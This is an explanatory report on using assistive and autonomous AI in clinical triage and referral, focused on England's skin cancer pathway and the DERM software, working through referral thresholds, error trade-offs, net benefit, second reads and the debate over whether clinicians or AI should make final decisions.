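# Assistive and autonomous AI in clinical triage and referral decisions

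## What triage and referral decide, and where AI can enter

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. Referral means sending a patient from one clinician or service to another, usually from a non-specialist to a specialist. Clinicians usually make both decisions before anyone knows the diagnosis, and a mistake in either can leave a sick patient waiting too long or give a well patient an appointment that someone else needed. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) have used AI on skin cancer referrals since 2020, and some services now let the software decide certain cases by itself.

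Non-specialist clinicians, meaning general practitioners (GPs), nurses, clinical officers and others without specialist training in the condition in question, control much of the access to specialists. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that outpatient specialists in most health systems require a referral from primary care or from another specialist. This arrangement, known as gatekeeping, protects scarce specialist time, but if a gatekeeper wrongly decides not to refer a patient, no specialist will see the patient to correct the mistake.

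### One changing mole

Suppose a woman in England notices that a mole on her calf has grown. She first has to decide whether to seek help, and where. She can ring her GP practice, and increasingly she can answer questions in the NHS App, where a new AI tool directs people to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or passes information to clinicians so that they can prioritise. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, a press release of July 2026, gives a target of reaching 200,000 patients within twelve months and all app users by April 2028. It reports one trial result, a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at a practice in Sussex. That result doesn't show how often the tool sent people to the right place, and Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reported that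 health leaders were questioning the evidence base. If the tool wrongly advises self-care, months may pass before any clinician looks at the mole. If it sends her to an emergency department unnecessarily, she loses an evening and takes up a place in the queue.

The GP decides next. For pigmented lesions, national guidelines offer a weighted seven-point checklist, set out in Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer*. Change in size, irregular shape and irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. The guidelines advise an urgent referral at three points. This mole has grown and measures 8 mm, so it scores three. At 5 mm it would have scored two, too low for an urgent referral on the checklist alone.

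When a GP urgently refers a patient for suspected cancer, a specialist service should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days, according to *Quality statement 2* (2016) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the NHS. This deadline does not apply if the GP reassures the patient or refers her routinely. About a third of people with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two common skin cancers most likely to spread, do not come through the urgent route, according to NHS England's *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022). One AI company told NICE that a routine wait can last up to twelve months, though the company has a commercial interest in the issue.

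The opposite error, urgently referring someone who does not have cancer, is far more common. According to official figures, only 6% to 8% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer. Each false alarm worries the patient, may mean a day off work, and takes up time that other patients need. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) puts dermatology referrals from UK primary care at 1.2 million a year, about 60% of them urgent. It also cites a backlog of 441,000 appointments in England in July 2024. People with painful inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis wait in that backlog while urgent referrals go ahead of them.

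At the hospital, a specialist team triages the patient again. Some patients go straight to a face-to-face appointment, including those with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer. For others, many areas now use teledermatology, in which trained staff photograph the mole, partly through a dermatoscope (a magnifying lens), and a clinician on the skin cancer team reviews the pictures. That clinician can discharge the patient, give advice about treatment, arrange a routine or urgent appointment, or book surgery directly. GPs with extra dermatology training may triage other skin lesions, but under NHS England's *A teledermatology roadmap* they may review urgent cancer referrals only if they belong to the specialist service. A wrong discharge is probably the most dangerous error on the pathway, because the patient goes home believing that the hospital has excluded cancer and will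 return only if she keeps watching for signs herself.

The last step is the appointment. The dermatologist reassures most patients and discharges them. If the mole looks malignant, or the dermatologist cannot exclude cancer, the team removes it or takes a biopsy, and a pathologist examines the tissue. An error at this final check means an unnecessary scar or a missed cancer. A face-to-face visit also allows an examination of the whole skin, which may reveal lesions that nobody photographed, though the clinical experts who advised NICE acknowledged that services currently lack the capacity for it.

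### Assistive or autonomous

AI can be used at any of these steps. It is assistive if a clinician must consider its output and decide before anything takes effect, and autonomous if the decision takes effect before a clinician has reviewed the case.

The system that NICE evaluated shows why the test applies to services, not products. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, classifies dermoscopic photographs of skin lesions. When it labels a lesion benign, one hospital may discharge the patient from the urgent pathway at once, with advice on what to watch for, which makes the software autonomous. Another may have a clinician check the decision before it takes effect (a "second read"), which makes it assistive. Even the first hospital uses DERM assistively in some cases, because a dermatologist reviews every lesion it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. In 2023, NHS England reported that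 consultant dermatologists were reviewing all cases in the deployments of the time, although the intended use did not require it. In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced what it called the largest rollout of autonomous medical AI in NHS history, across all 18 trusts in the South East.

The test is crude. A clinician who approves forty AI decisions in ten minutes has reviewed them as far as it is concerned.

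### Five arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, clinicians see the AI's advice only after making their own judgement. The GP examines the mole and records a decision, then sees the AI's output and may revise that decision. This takes longer than either judgement alone, but it preserves an independent human opinion and lets researchers identify which decisions the AI changed and whether the changes were improvements.

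More often the AI's advice comes first, and the clinician opens a case with it already on the screen. Both arrangements are assistive. This one is quicker, but it exposes the clinician to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. The NHS App tool belongs here for now, if UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* is accurate in reporting that clinicians review all of its advice during the trial and can override it.

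AI can also set the order in which patients are seen, while a clinician still sees every one. Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed ten studies of software that reads referrals, mostly free-text letters, and sorts them by urgency, condition or eligibility. Eight of the ten were still at the prototype stage, and only one, in Chile, had reached a live hospital, where staff used it voluntarily to correct human misclassifications. The search ended in February 2024, so the review misses most work with recent language models. Performance varied widely. One British model, built on 413 letters to spine surgeons, identified just under half of the urgent ones and wrongly marked a quarter of the others as urgent. Waiting time matters for diseases such as melanoma, and unless staff check the order before it takes effect, the AI is acting autonomously in setting how long patients wait.

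In the fourth arrangement, AI clears low-risk cases and defers the rest, meaning it passes them to a clinician instead of deciding them. DERM without a second read works this way, deferring every lesion it does not find benign. Only its clearances take effect without review, so the error that can reach a patient directly is a missed cancer. False alarms go to a clinician and take time to review, but they need not lead to an appointment.

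Finally, AI can decide every eligible case, whether the outcome is to refer the patient or not. A version of DERM for ordinary smartphones, which Skin Analytics (2026) launched in June for use in pharmacies, primary care and community settings, comes close to this. According to the company, it identifies lesions of no concern and flags suspect ones for medical assessment, with no clinician reviewing the result. The software then makes the gatekeeper's decision about who goes further, so its false alarms as well as its misses affect which patients are referred.

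Autonomous systems exclude many patients by design, so "every eligible case" covers fewer patients than it may suggest. DERM is for adults only and does not assess lesions under hair, on mucous membranes, on palms or soles, or involving nails. NICE found that studies of DERM excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions for such reasons. In routine NHS use, about 25% were ineligible. NICE also recommends a clinician's review for everyone with black or brown skin until more data exist. Patients can also refuse. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues ran an autonomous pathway at two hospital sites and reported 86% consent, according to conference results in HealthDay's *EADV* (2026). The AI's discharge rates there were 37% and 32%, but the actual rates fell to 31% and 25% after exclusions.

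These exclusions have a safety purpose, and teledermatology also has exclusions (the company's economic model assumed that 90% of patients were eligible for teledermatology and 81% for DERM). But an accuracy figure for eligible lesions cannot be applied to the whole clinic. The excluded lesions are also not a random sample, since those on palms and soles carry a higher risk of cancer and are more common in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups.

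### The American billing classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains an official version of the distinction for a different purpose. It publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set American physicians use to report their services for payment. *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output and the role of that output in care. The right-hand column below applies the test of whether a decision takes effect before review.

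| AMA class | What the software produces | What the physician does | By the test of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score and no conclusion | Interprets and reports | Assistive |
| Augmentative | A score, index or category, with no independent conclusion | Uses it in managing the patient | Normally assistive |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or action | Accepts or rejects it | Assistive |
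| Autonomous, Level II | A recommended action that goes ahead unless stopped | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it | Autonomous if nobody reviews the case in time |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Oversees, and may intervene | Autonomous |

The two schemes differ at Level I. DERM with a second read would probably count as autonomous under the AMA's definitions, because the software draws the conclusion itself, although nothing happens until a clinician agrees. Richard Frank, who helped to draft the taxonomy, says in AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices will still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician". An American product with an "autonomous" code may therefore still require a physician's decision on every patient. The AMA's approach makes sense for billing, because a payer needs to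 know how much of the interpretive work the physician did. The classes are now widely used. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes accepted under them, compared with a single AI code in 2021.

### Counting the errors

Comparing these arrangements means counting right and wrong decisions. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients urgently referred for a suspicious mole, 60 have skin cancer, which is close to the rate for such referrals in England. An AI flags some of the patients for a dermatologist and clears the others.

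| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 282 | 339 |
| Cleared | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, here 57 of 60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test clears, here 658 of 940, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 57 of 339, or 17%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it, 658 of 661, or 99.5%.

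Negative predictive value is high for almost any test when the disease is uncommon. Skin Analytics states in its October release that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time", which appears to be a negative predictive value. In the table, a test with the same 99.5% value misses three of 60 cancers, and a service that cleared all 1,000 patients without looking at them would still score 94%.

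Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If the same AI were used in a pharmacy where only 20 of 1,000 customers had cancer, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it would flag 19 of the 20 and raise 294 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would drop from 17% in the hospital to 6%, and the number of false alarms per cancer found would rise from about five to about fifteen. Sensitivity and specificity are steadier, but they can also shift with the mix of patients. Changing the referral threshold, the probability of disease above which a patient is referred, raises one and lowers the other.

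All four measures depend on knowing who had cancer. Studies establish this with a reference standard, ideally a biopsy, but surgeons do not biopsy moles that look harmless. One DERM study that NICE reviewed used a single dermatologist's opinion in place of the missing biopsies, which made the committee concerned about bias. If that dermatologist and the AI both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the study would have counted it as a correct clearance.

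## Weighing missed diagnoses against unnecessary referrals

Sensitivity reflects missed diagnoses and specificity reflects unnecessary referrals, but neither accounts for how harmful each error is. To choose between an AI that refers more patients and one that refers fewer, a hospital also has to decide how many unnecessary referrals it would accept to avoid one missed cancer. Any referral rule implies such a number, even if nobody has written it down, and simple algebra is enough to calculate it.

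### The referral threshold

Take a patient whose probability of having the disease is p. Let B be the benefit of referring someone who has the disease, compared with not referring them. Let H be the harm of referring someone who does not have it, which includes worry, a day off work, perhaps a scar, and the specialist's time. If the clinician refers this patient, the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. Referral is worthwhile when

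pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the referral threshold, which depends only on the ratio of B to H. The threshold is 10% if missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

B depends on what happens to a sick patient who is not referred. Good advice at discharge about what to watch for reduces the harm from a missed referral, which justifies a somewhat higher referral threshold.

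A service's referral threshold t also implies a value for B/H, which is (1 − t)/t. At a threshold of 3%, the ratio is 97/3, so the service is acting as if one missed cancer is about as bad as 32 unnecessary referrals.

### England's 3%

NICE used the 3% figure to set the criteria in *Suspected cancer*, the guideline that GPs in England follow for urgent referrals. According to NICE, few recommendations in the previous edition corresponded to a risk below 5%. The group revising it wanted a lower figure to improve diagnosis, considered the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of widening the criteria, and agreed on a positive predictive value of 3%. By the formula, moving from 5% to 3% meant that one missed cancer counted as much as 32 unnecessary referrals, up from 19.

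NICE set the 3% threshold through an approach that its *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes as consensus-based and pragmatic, not by estimating H and B. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) says that robust evaluation of the 2015 change is lacking, apart from some research that found little effect on the time to diagnosis.

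The threshold also has exceptions. NICE used a threshold below 3% for children and young people, without specifying a figure, and did not apply the threshold to routine referrals or to tests that GPs can readily order themselves, such as chest X-rays. For melanoma, the guideline's main criterion is a score of three on the seven-point checklist, which has no percentage attached, so the ratio of 32 is not an official valuation of a missed melanoma. NICE normally advises a non-urgent referral for suspected basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that grows slowly and rarely spreads.

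Reading 3% as a rule for individuals is also a problem because a symptom's positive predictive value is an average over everyone who has it, including some people at very low risk. Nicholson and colleagues give the example of CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Among women at or above the usual cut-off of 35 units, 9% have ovarian cancer, but a woman whose result is exactly 35 has a risk of about 1%. Risk also depends on age. At a level of 38, the estimated risk is 0.6% for a 45-year-old and 3.1% for a 70-year-old. In 2026 NICE introduced CA125 cut-offs that vary by age. AI that estimates each patient's risk could apply the formula more precisely than a list of symptoms can, if its estimates are accurate.

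Nicholson and colleagues would also let the threshold vary with the investigation. A cheap test that does little harm, such as a chest X-ray, justifies a low threshold, while an endoscopy justifies a higher one, because the two have different values of H in the formula.

Another option for patients below the threshold is a cheaper assessment before any referral to a specialist. NICE's *January 2020 Surveillance of suspected cancer* (2020) reports that certain mouth symptoms fell below the 3% threshold when a GP assessed them. The guideline committee thought they could exceed it when someone with more expertise did the assessment, so the guideline sends these patients to a dentist first. The committee judged that fewer unnecessary hospital referrals balanced the risk of a short delay. The review also records an objection that the extra step causes needless delay and may limit access for people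 with fewer resources. Placing AI between a GP and a dermatologist involves much the same trade-off between avoiding unnecessary referrals and risking delay.

### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis compares tests by the value of the decisions they lead to, using the referral threshold as an exchange rate between the two errors. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

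True positives are referred patients who have the disease, and false positives are referred patients who don't. The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so it converts unnecessary referrals into the same unit as cancers found. At a 3% threshold it is about 0.031, so about 32 unnecessary referrals offset one cancer found.

Two policies require no test: referring nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and referring everybody. A test is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both. Analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds because people disagree about the threshold t, and sometimes the disagreement does not affect the choice.

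### A thousand urgent skin referrals

About 6% of urgent skin referrals in England turn out to be cancer. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, analysed data that Skin Analytics supplied from two centres and calculated that DERM had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. The left-hand column below applies these figures to 1,000 patients. The right-hand column uses the same sensitivity and specificity but a cancer rate of only 1%, which might occur if GPs referred far more freely or if people could walk in without a referral.

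| | 6% have cancer | 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 57.7 | 9.6 |
| Cancers missed | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Patients flagged unnecessarily | 325 | 343 |
| Patients rightly discharged | 615 | 647 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Unnecessary assessments avoided per cancer missed | 263 | 1,660 |

In the 6% group, the AI spares 615 people an unnecessary assessment but misses 2.3 cancers. Sending all 1,000 to a dermatologist is better only if one missed cancer outweighs about 263 unnecessary assessments. About 0.38% of the patients whom the AI clears have cancer, so referring them makes sense only if the referral threshold is below that.

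In the 1% group, patients the AI clears are even less likely to have cancer, but it raises about 36 false alarms for each cancer it finds, compared with fewer than six in the 6% group. The next table gives the net benefit of each policy, in cancers found per 1,000 patients after subtracting a penalty for false alarms. Referring nobody would have a net benefit of zero throughout.

| Threshold | Unnecessary referrals equal to one missed cancer | AI, 6% cancer | Refer all, 6% cancer | AI, 1% cancer | Refer all, 1% cancer |
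|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| 3% | 32 | 47.6 | 30.9 | −1.0 | −20.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 40.5 | 10.5 | −8.4 | −42.1 |

For ordinary urgent referrals, referring only the patients the AI flags is better than referring everyone at any threshold above 0.38%, so people who disagree widely about how much a missed cancer matters could still agree to use it. But at 1% prevalence and a 3% threshold, referring the patients it flags is slightly worse than referring nobody.

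That last result probably understates DERM's benefit. A dermatologist usually looks at a flagged patient's photographs before anyone books an appointment. This review does less harm than an unnecessary urgent referral, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging patients. But the comparison with referring everyone overstates the benefit, because dermatologists at many hospitals already sort photographs without the AI.

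The balance also depends heavily on what counts as a cancer. In the data Walton and colleagues used, about 18% of lesions warranted a referral, three times the share in the example. Only about 6% warranted an urgent one, mainly for melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. Nearly all the other lesions that warranted a referral were basal cell carcinomas or Bowen's disease, a very early form of squamous cell carcinoma. Most of the cancers that DERM would have wrongly discharged were basal cell carcinomas. A single value of B cannot represent both these and melanomas, because a late diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma may mean a larger operation, whereas a late diagnosis of melanoma can be fatal.

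### The price of a second read

The assessors advising NICE estimated that if DERM alone detected 95% of cancers, a second read of its discharges could raise detection to about 98%. Among 60 cancers, that would mean finding 58.8 instead of 57.

To find those extra cancers, the readers send many other patients back into the pathway. NICE cites evidence that they overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. DERM discharges about 618 of every 1,000 patients, so the readers add 247 to 309 assessments, or roughly 137 to 172 for each additional cancer. They must also review all 618 cases, and at the company's price of £17 each, the reading alone costs about £5,800 per additional cancer.

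These figures are an illustration, since no single hospital supplied all four. The prevalence comes from national referrals, the specificity from Birmingham and London, the gain in sensitivity from Leicestershire, and the overturn rate from Birmingham and West Suffolk.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), the source of the overturn rate, counted a discharge as "overturned" when the second reader sent the case to a hospital dermatologist. The dermatologist reviewed the photographs and records remotely, then recommended discharge, a biopsy or surgery, or follow-up. An overturned discharge therefore did not establish that the AI had missed anything, and it did not automatically lead to a clinic visit.

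With the older version of DERM, readers overturned 583 discharges and 12 of those patients had skin cancer, or about 49 extra assessments per cancer. With the newer version, they overturned 734 and found no cancers. The hospital dermatologists discharged 270 of the 734. Some of the others may have needed treatment for a pre-cancer or another skin condition, so an extra assessment that finds no cancer isn't always wasted.

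A government-commissioned evaluation helps check the illustration because its counts of overturned discharges and cancers come from the same patients. According to *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary from NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research collaboration in south-east England, second readers overturned 754 discharges and found seven cancers. That is about 108 extra assessments per cancer, somewhat fewer than in the illustration. Most of the seven cancers were low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

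The guideline treats one missed cancer as equal in harm to 32 unnecessary urgent referrals. The second read leads to 137 to 172 extra assessments for each additional cancer it finds, so it is worthwhile if an extra assessment does less than about a fifth of the harm of an unnecessary urgent referral, ignoring the time readers spend on cases they leave unchanged. A remote review of photographs does much less harm than an urgent referral, but if most of the cancers found are low-risk, the harm per assessment has to be even lower than a fifth.

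### How unnecessary referrals cause missed diagnoses

The calculations above treat H as a fixed harm to the person referred. In a full clinic, the harm also falls on other patients, some of whom have cancer.

Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments a week, enough for the 60 urgent and 40 routine patients referred to it. If urgent referrals rise to 70 a week, the clinic takes ten appointments from the routine list, because urgent referrals have a deadline. Forty routine patients still arrive each week, but the clinic sees only 30 of them. After a year, the routine queue is 520 people longer, and someone who joins the end of it waits about 17 weeks longer than before.

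Dermatology in England has followed a similar course. Thomas and colleagues report that urgent skin cancer referrals rose from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20, while the share of routine dermatology patients seen within the 18-week target fell from over 94% to 80%. By July 2024 it was 63%, according to NICE, though the pandemic accounts for some of the later decline. Hospitals often cancel routine clinics to make room for urgent patients, and about a quarter of melanomas are found at routine referrals or follow-up appointments. An unnecessary urgent referral can therefore delay another patient's melanoma diagnosis.

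An unnecessary referral does more harm as the clinic fills, so a referral threshold that suits a clinic with spare appointments is too low for one without them. Lowering it further to catch more cancers at referral may mean diagnosing others later. Long routine waits also give GPs a reason to refer urgently when in doubt, which makes routine waits longer. Software that marks too many patient messages as urgent can create the same kind of queue.

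It is unclear how many diagnoses come late for this reason, or how much AI would help. Health Innovation East Midlands, an NHS-backed body, reports that a pilot of DERM freed 1,450 outpatient appointments for patients without suspected cancer and saved just over 2.5 minutes of clinical time per patient. NIHR ARC KSS estimated a saving of 2,600 dermatologist appointments a year at a trust with 4,320 suspected skin cancer referrals. Staff in that evaluation said capacity had been transformed, but the evaluators could not tell whether DERM or teledermatology in general was responsible.

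Clinical experts advising NICE were also concerned that DERM might move dermatologists' work to the routine queue without reducing it. DERM recognises only certain kinds of harmless lesion, and many patients it removes from the urgent queue may still need a dermatologist for another skin condition. They would then join the routine queue, when an urgent appointment might have given them a diagnosis and treatment advice on the same day. Walton and colleagues found no waiting-time data from any DERM study that could show whether this happens.

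### Who sets the threshold

A guideline body sets the threshold for a GP's urgent referral, but when AI assesses the patient, the manufacturer makes much of that choice. Skin Analytics set the cut-offs in DERM to detect at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and two kinds of pre-cancer, according to Thomas and colleagues. DERM outputs the most serious diagnosis whose cut-off a lesion crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. A lesion that is probably a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis (a common warty growth) is still labelled melanoma if it crosses the melanoma cut-off.

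A sensitivity target sets the share of cancers that the AI should find but does not limit the number of false alarms needed to find them, so it is not the same as a referral threshold. A hospital and a walk-in service could buy the same software with the same target and get very different value from it, as in the 6% and 1% examples.

A software update can also change the balance without any change in hospital policy. After DERM's update in April 2022, the share of benign lesions it cleared at the two hospitals rose from 41–49% to 70–73%. Its sensitivity for melanoma did not fall, but its sensitivity for all the lesions it was meant to refer, including pre-cancers, fell from 93–95% to 87–90%. Skin Analytics later told Walton and colleagues that the version then in use had different thresholds again, so it is uncertain how well the published accuracy figures apply to current practice.

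Hospitals still control some of the trade-off between missed diagnoses and unnecessary referrals. Thomas and colleagues, three of whom worked for Skin Analytics, report that local clinical teams agreed which recommendation should follow each diagnosis. A hospital can also add a second read, which in effect lowers the referral threshold for patients the AI would discharge.

*Development and validation of multivariable machine learning algorithms* describes models that use routine blood tests to estimate cancer risk in urgently referred patients. The risk thresholds can vary by type of cancer and by local needs and capacity. Local thresholds make sense if queues differ, but patients with the same risk could then receive different decisions in neighbouring towns.

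### Patients, clinicians and payers

Whoever sets the threshold has to choose who judges how serious each error is. The patient bears the consequences of a missed cancer. Lay members of the committee advising NICE preferred a face-to-face assessment of suspicious lesions, and were particularly worried about AI working without a professional's review because skin cancer can be fatal. But in a survey that Walton and colleagues cite, with 266 respondents and a 38% response rate, most respondents would rather have a computer assess their lesion than wait weeks to see a dermatologist in person.

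Clinicians have their own reasons to be cautious. A dermatologist who discharges a melanoma may face a complaint and will probably remember the case for years, while one who keeps a harmless mole on the pathway seldom hears about it again. NIHR ARC KSS called the second readers' decisions risk averse. In Leicestershire, only 17% of the consultants surveyed agreed that lesions the AI classed as benign did not need review by a dermatologist, although Walton and colleagues note that the survey's response rate is unknown. Some clinicians worry instead that DERM labels too many low-risk lesions as high-risk and will lead to more biopsies.

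Payers value specificity because they see unnecessary assessments as a cost repeated hundreds of times. The result of Skin Analytics' economic model depended heavily on the specificity of the alternative, teledermatology without AI. NICE reports estimates of that specificity from 35% to 84.3%. Walton and colleagues thought the model might overstate the savings from specificity, and objected that the model gave services a disincentive to diagnose and treat basal cell carcinomas correctly.

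The government-commissioned evaluation estimated that DERM in hospitals returned £1.70 for every pound spent, and that removing the second read could raise this to £2.00. In primary care, removing it would lower the return from £1.10 to £1.00. But NIHR ARC KSS acknowledges that the evaluation had little data on the impact of missed cancers or on quality-of-life effects such as anxiety, which are a large part of the harm of an unnecessary referral. The evaluation could therefore put a price on dermatologists' time much more confidently than on a missed cancer or an unnecessary referral.

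## The arguments for a clinician's final decision and for AI deciding alone

The main American medical organisations hold that a clinician should make the final decision, whatever the AI recommends. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argued the opposite. It predicted that AI alone would give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians used AI. The essay was written by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an AI health company. It covers far more than triage and referral, but much of the work is the same, since those decisions also require finding out what might be wrong with a patient and choosing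 what to do next.

### The case for the clinician

The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists. The American College of Physicians says AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' own reasoning, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society have published a framework on the physician's role. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) reports that they expect technology to change individual tasks but leave physicians with five lasting responsibilities, including clinical judgment and the human connection with patients. "Physicians have to be in the loop," AMA chief executive John Whyte said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

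The phrase "in the loop" is vague. The AMA's own billing classes include software that starts an action automatically while a physician oversees it and may intervene. With such software, a physician could be in the loop without having looked at the case before the decision took effect.

One reason to have a clinician decide is that the record may omit what matters most. In Advisory Board's article, Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, describes several occasions when a patient's scans and coma score had not changed but something seemed wrong to her. She acted on that instinct each time, and believes that relying on the data would have led to a different outcome. Such stories are hard to weigh because people tend to remember the hunches that proved right. To find out whether intuition improves triage, researchers would also have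 to count the stable patients whom clinicians sent for unnecessary scans on a hunch, and the deteriorating patients about whom they had no hunch.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a more testable version of the argument. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), which sets out his exchange with Emanuel and Baker-Butler, he accepts that AI will often beat doctors if it starts from a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes hinder it. But someone has to gather those facts, and patients often don't know which parts of their story matter. A woman who rings about an 8 mm mole and forgets to mention that it has grown loses two of the three points she needs for an urgent referral in England. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described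 them than when it received written clinical summaries.

Wachter expects AI to solve this problem eventually. His more lasting objection is that clinicians do more than choose a diagnosis and a treatment. He calls overlooking the rest of their work the doorman fallacy. As TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains, people expected automatic doors to make doormen redundant, but luxury buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Similarly, doctors break bad news and help patients decide what they want. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes Whyte making much the same point, that "medicine is not a collection of tasks."

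In referral decisions, this objection applies mainly to patients' preferences. Suppose two patients each have a 4% chance of skin cancer, just above England's 3% referral threshold. One is 45 and wants to be certain. The other is 92, finds hospital visits exhausting and would refuse surgery. Referral would help the second patient less and harm her more, so her threshold should be higher, but software with a single cut-off would refer both. A clinician could ask what each patient wants, but so could software, and a hurried GP may not ask. Human contact can also come from someone other than the decision-maker. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad imagines that the JAMA essay's writers would prefer AI and a kind local nurse to a trip to an oncologist's office.

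Supporters of this view also want someone to be accountable. Ackerson argues that a person has to answer for the outcome when an algorithm is confident and wrong. But holding a clinician accountable does not improve the decision, and it may be unfair. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asked whether it was fair for a physician to be sued after trusting software that had been right the last 20 times.

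The physician Sumant Ranji questions the evidence for letting AI decide alone. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he argues that many of the studies favouring AI measure processes, such as ordering the recommended test, and that decades of work on quality improvement have shown that better processes do not necessarily produce better outcomes, such as recovery. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

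Ranji is right about what the evidence lacks, but the Kenyan trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians reduced its benefit. The same standard applies to Ranji's side, so anyone who wants a clinician to review every AI decision should be able to show that the review improves patients' outcomes.

### The case for AI alone

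Emanuel and colleagues reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks. These are getting relevant information from patients, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The table gives an example of the evidence for each task, as reported by Medical Economics and by epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). AMIE in the table is Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, a system that interviews patients.

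| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting complaints | AMIE in 159 simulated consultations | 97% rated favourably | 50% rated favourably |
| Diagnosis | ChatGPT o3 on 377 complex cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | A Microsoft system on 56 difficult cases | Correct diagnosis about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
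| Treatment | AMIE in 159 simulated consultations | Appropriate in 90% | Appropriate in 37% |
| Chronic disease | A voice-based AI adjusting insulin doses | Median of 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days |

Only the insulin study was a randomised trial in real patients, and it tested the AI on one narrow task. The physicians in the Microsoft comparison worked without help they would normally have. None of these figures counts missed diagnoses and unnecessary referrals separately, so they cannot fill in the tables a triage service needs. Difficult cases are also a poor test of triage ability, because most triage patients are not seriously ill and the skill lies in finding the few who are.

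The essay's most disputed claim is that a physician who corrects a superior AI will usually make its decision worse. Emanuel argues in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that as AI improves, it leaves fewer mistakes to catch, so any change a doctor makes is more likely to be a mistake.

This can be written as a condition. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

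ec > (1 − e)w

Emanuel's example is an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, so it makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches that mistake but wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions adds about ten new mistakes. If the AI is right only 90% of the time, it gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A doctor who catches half of those mistakes and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions removes 50 mistakes and adds nine.

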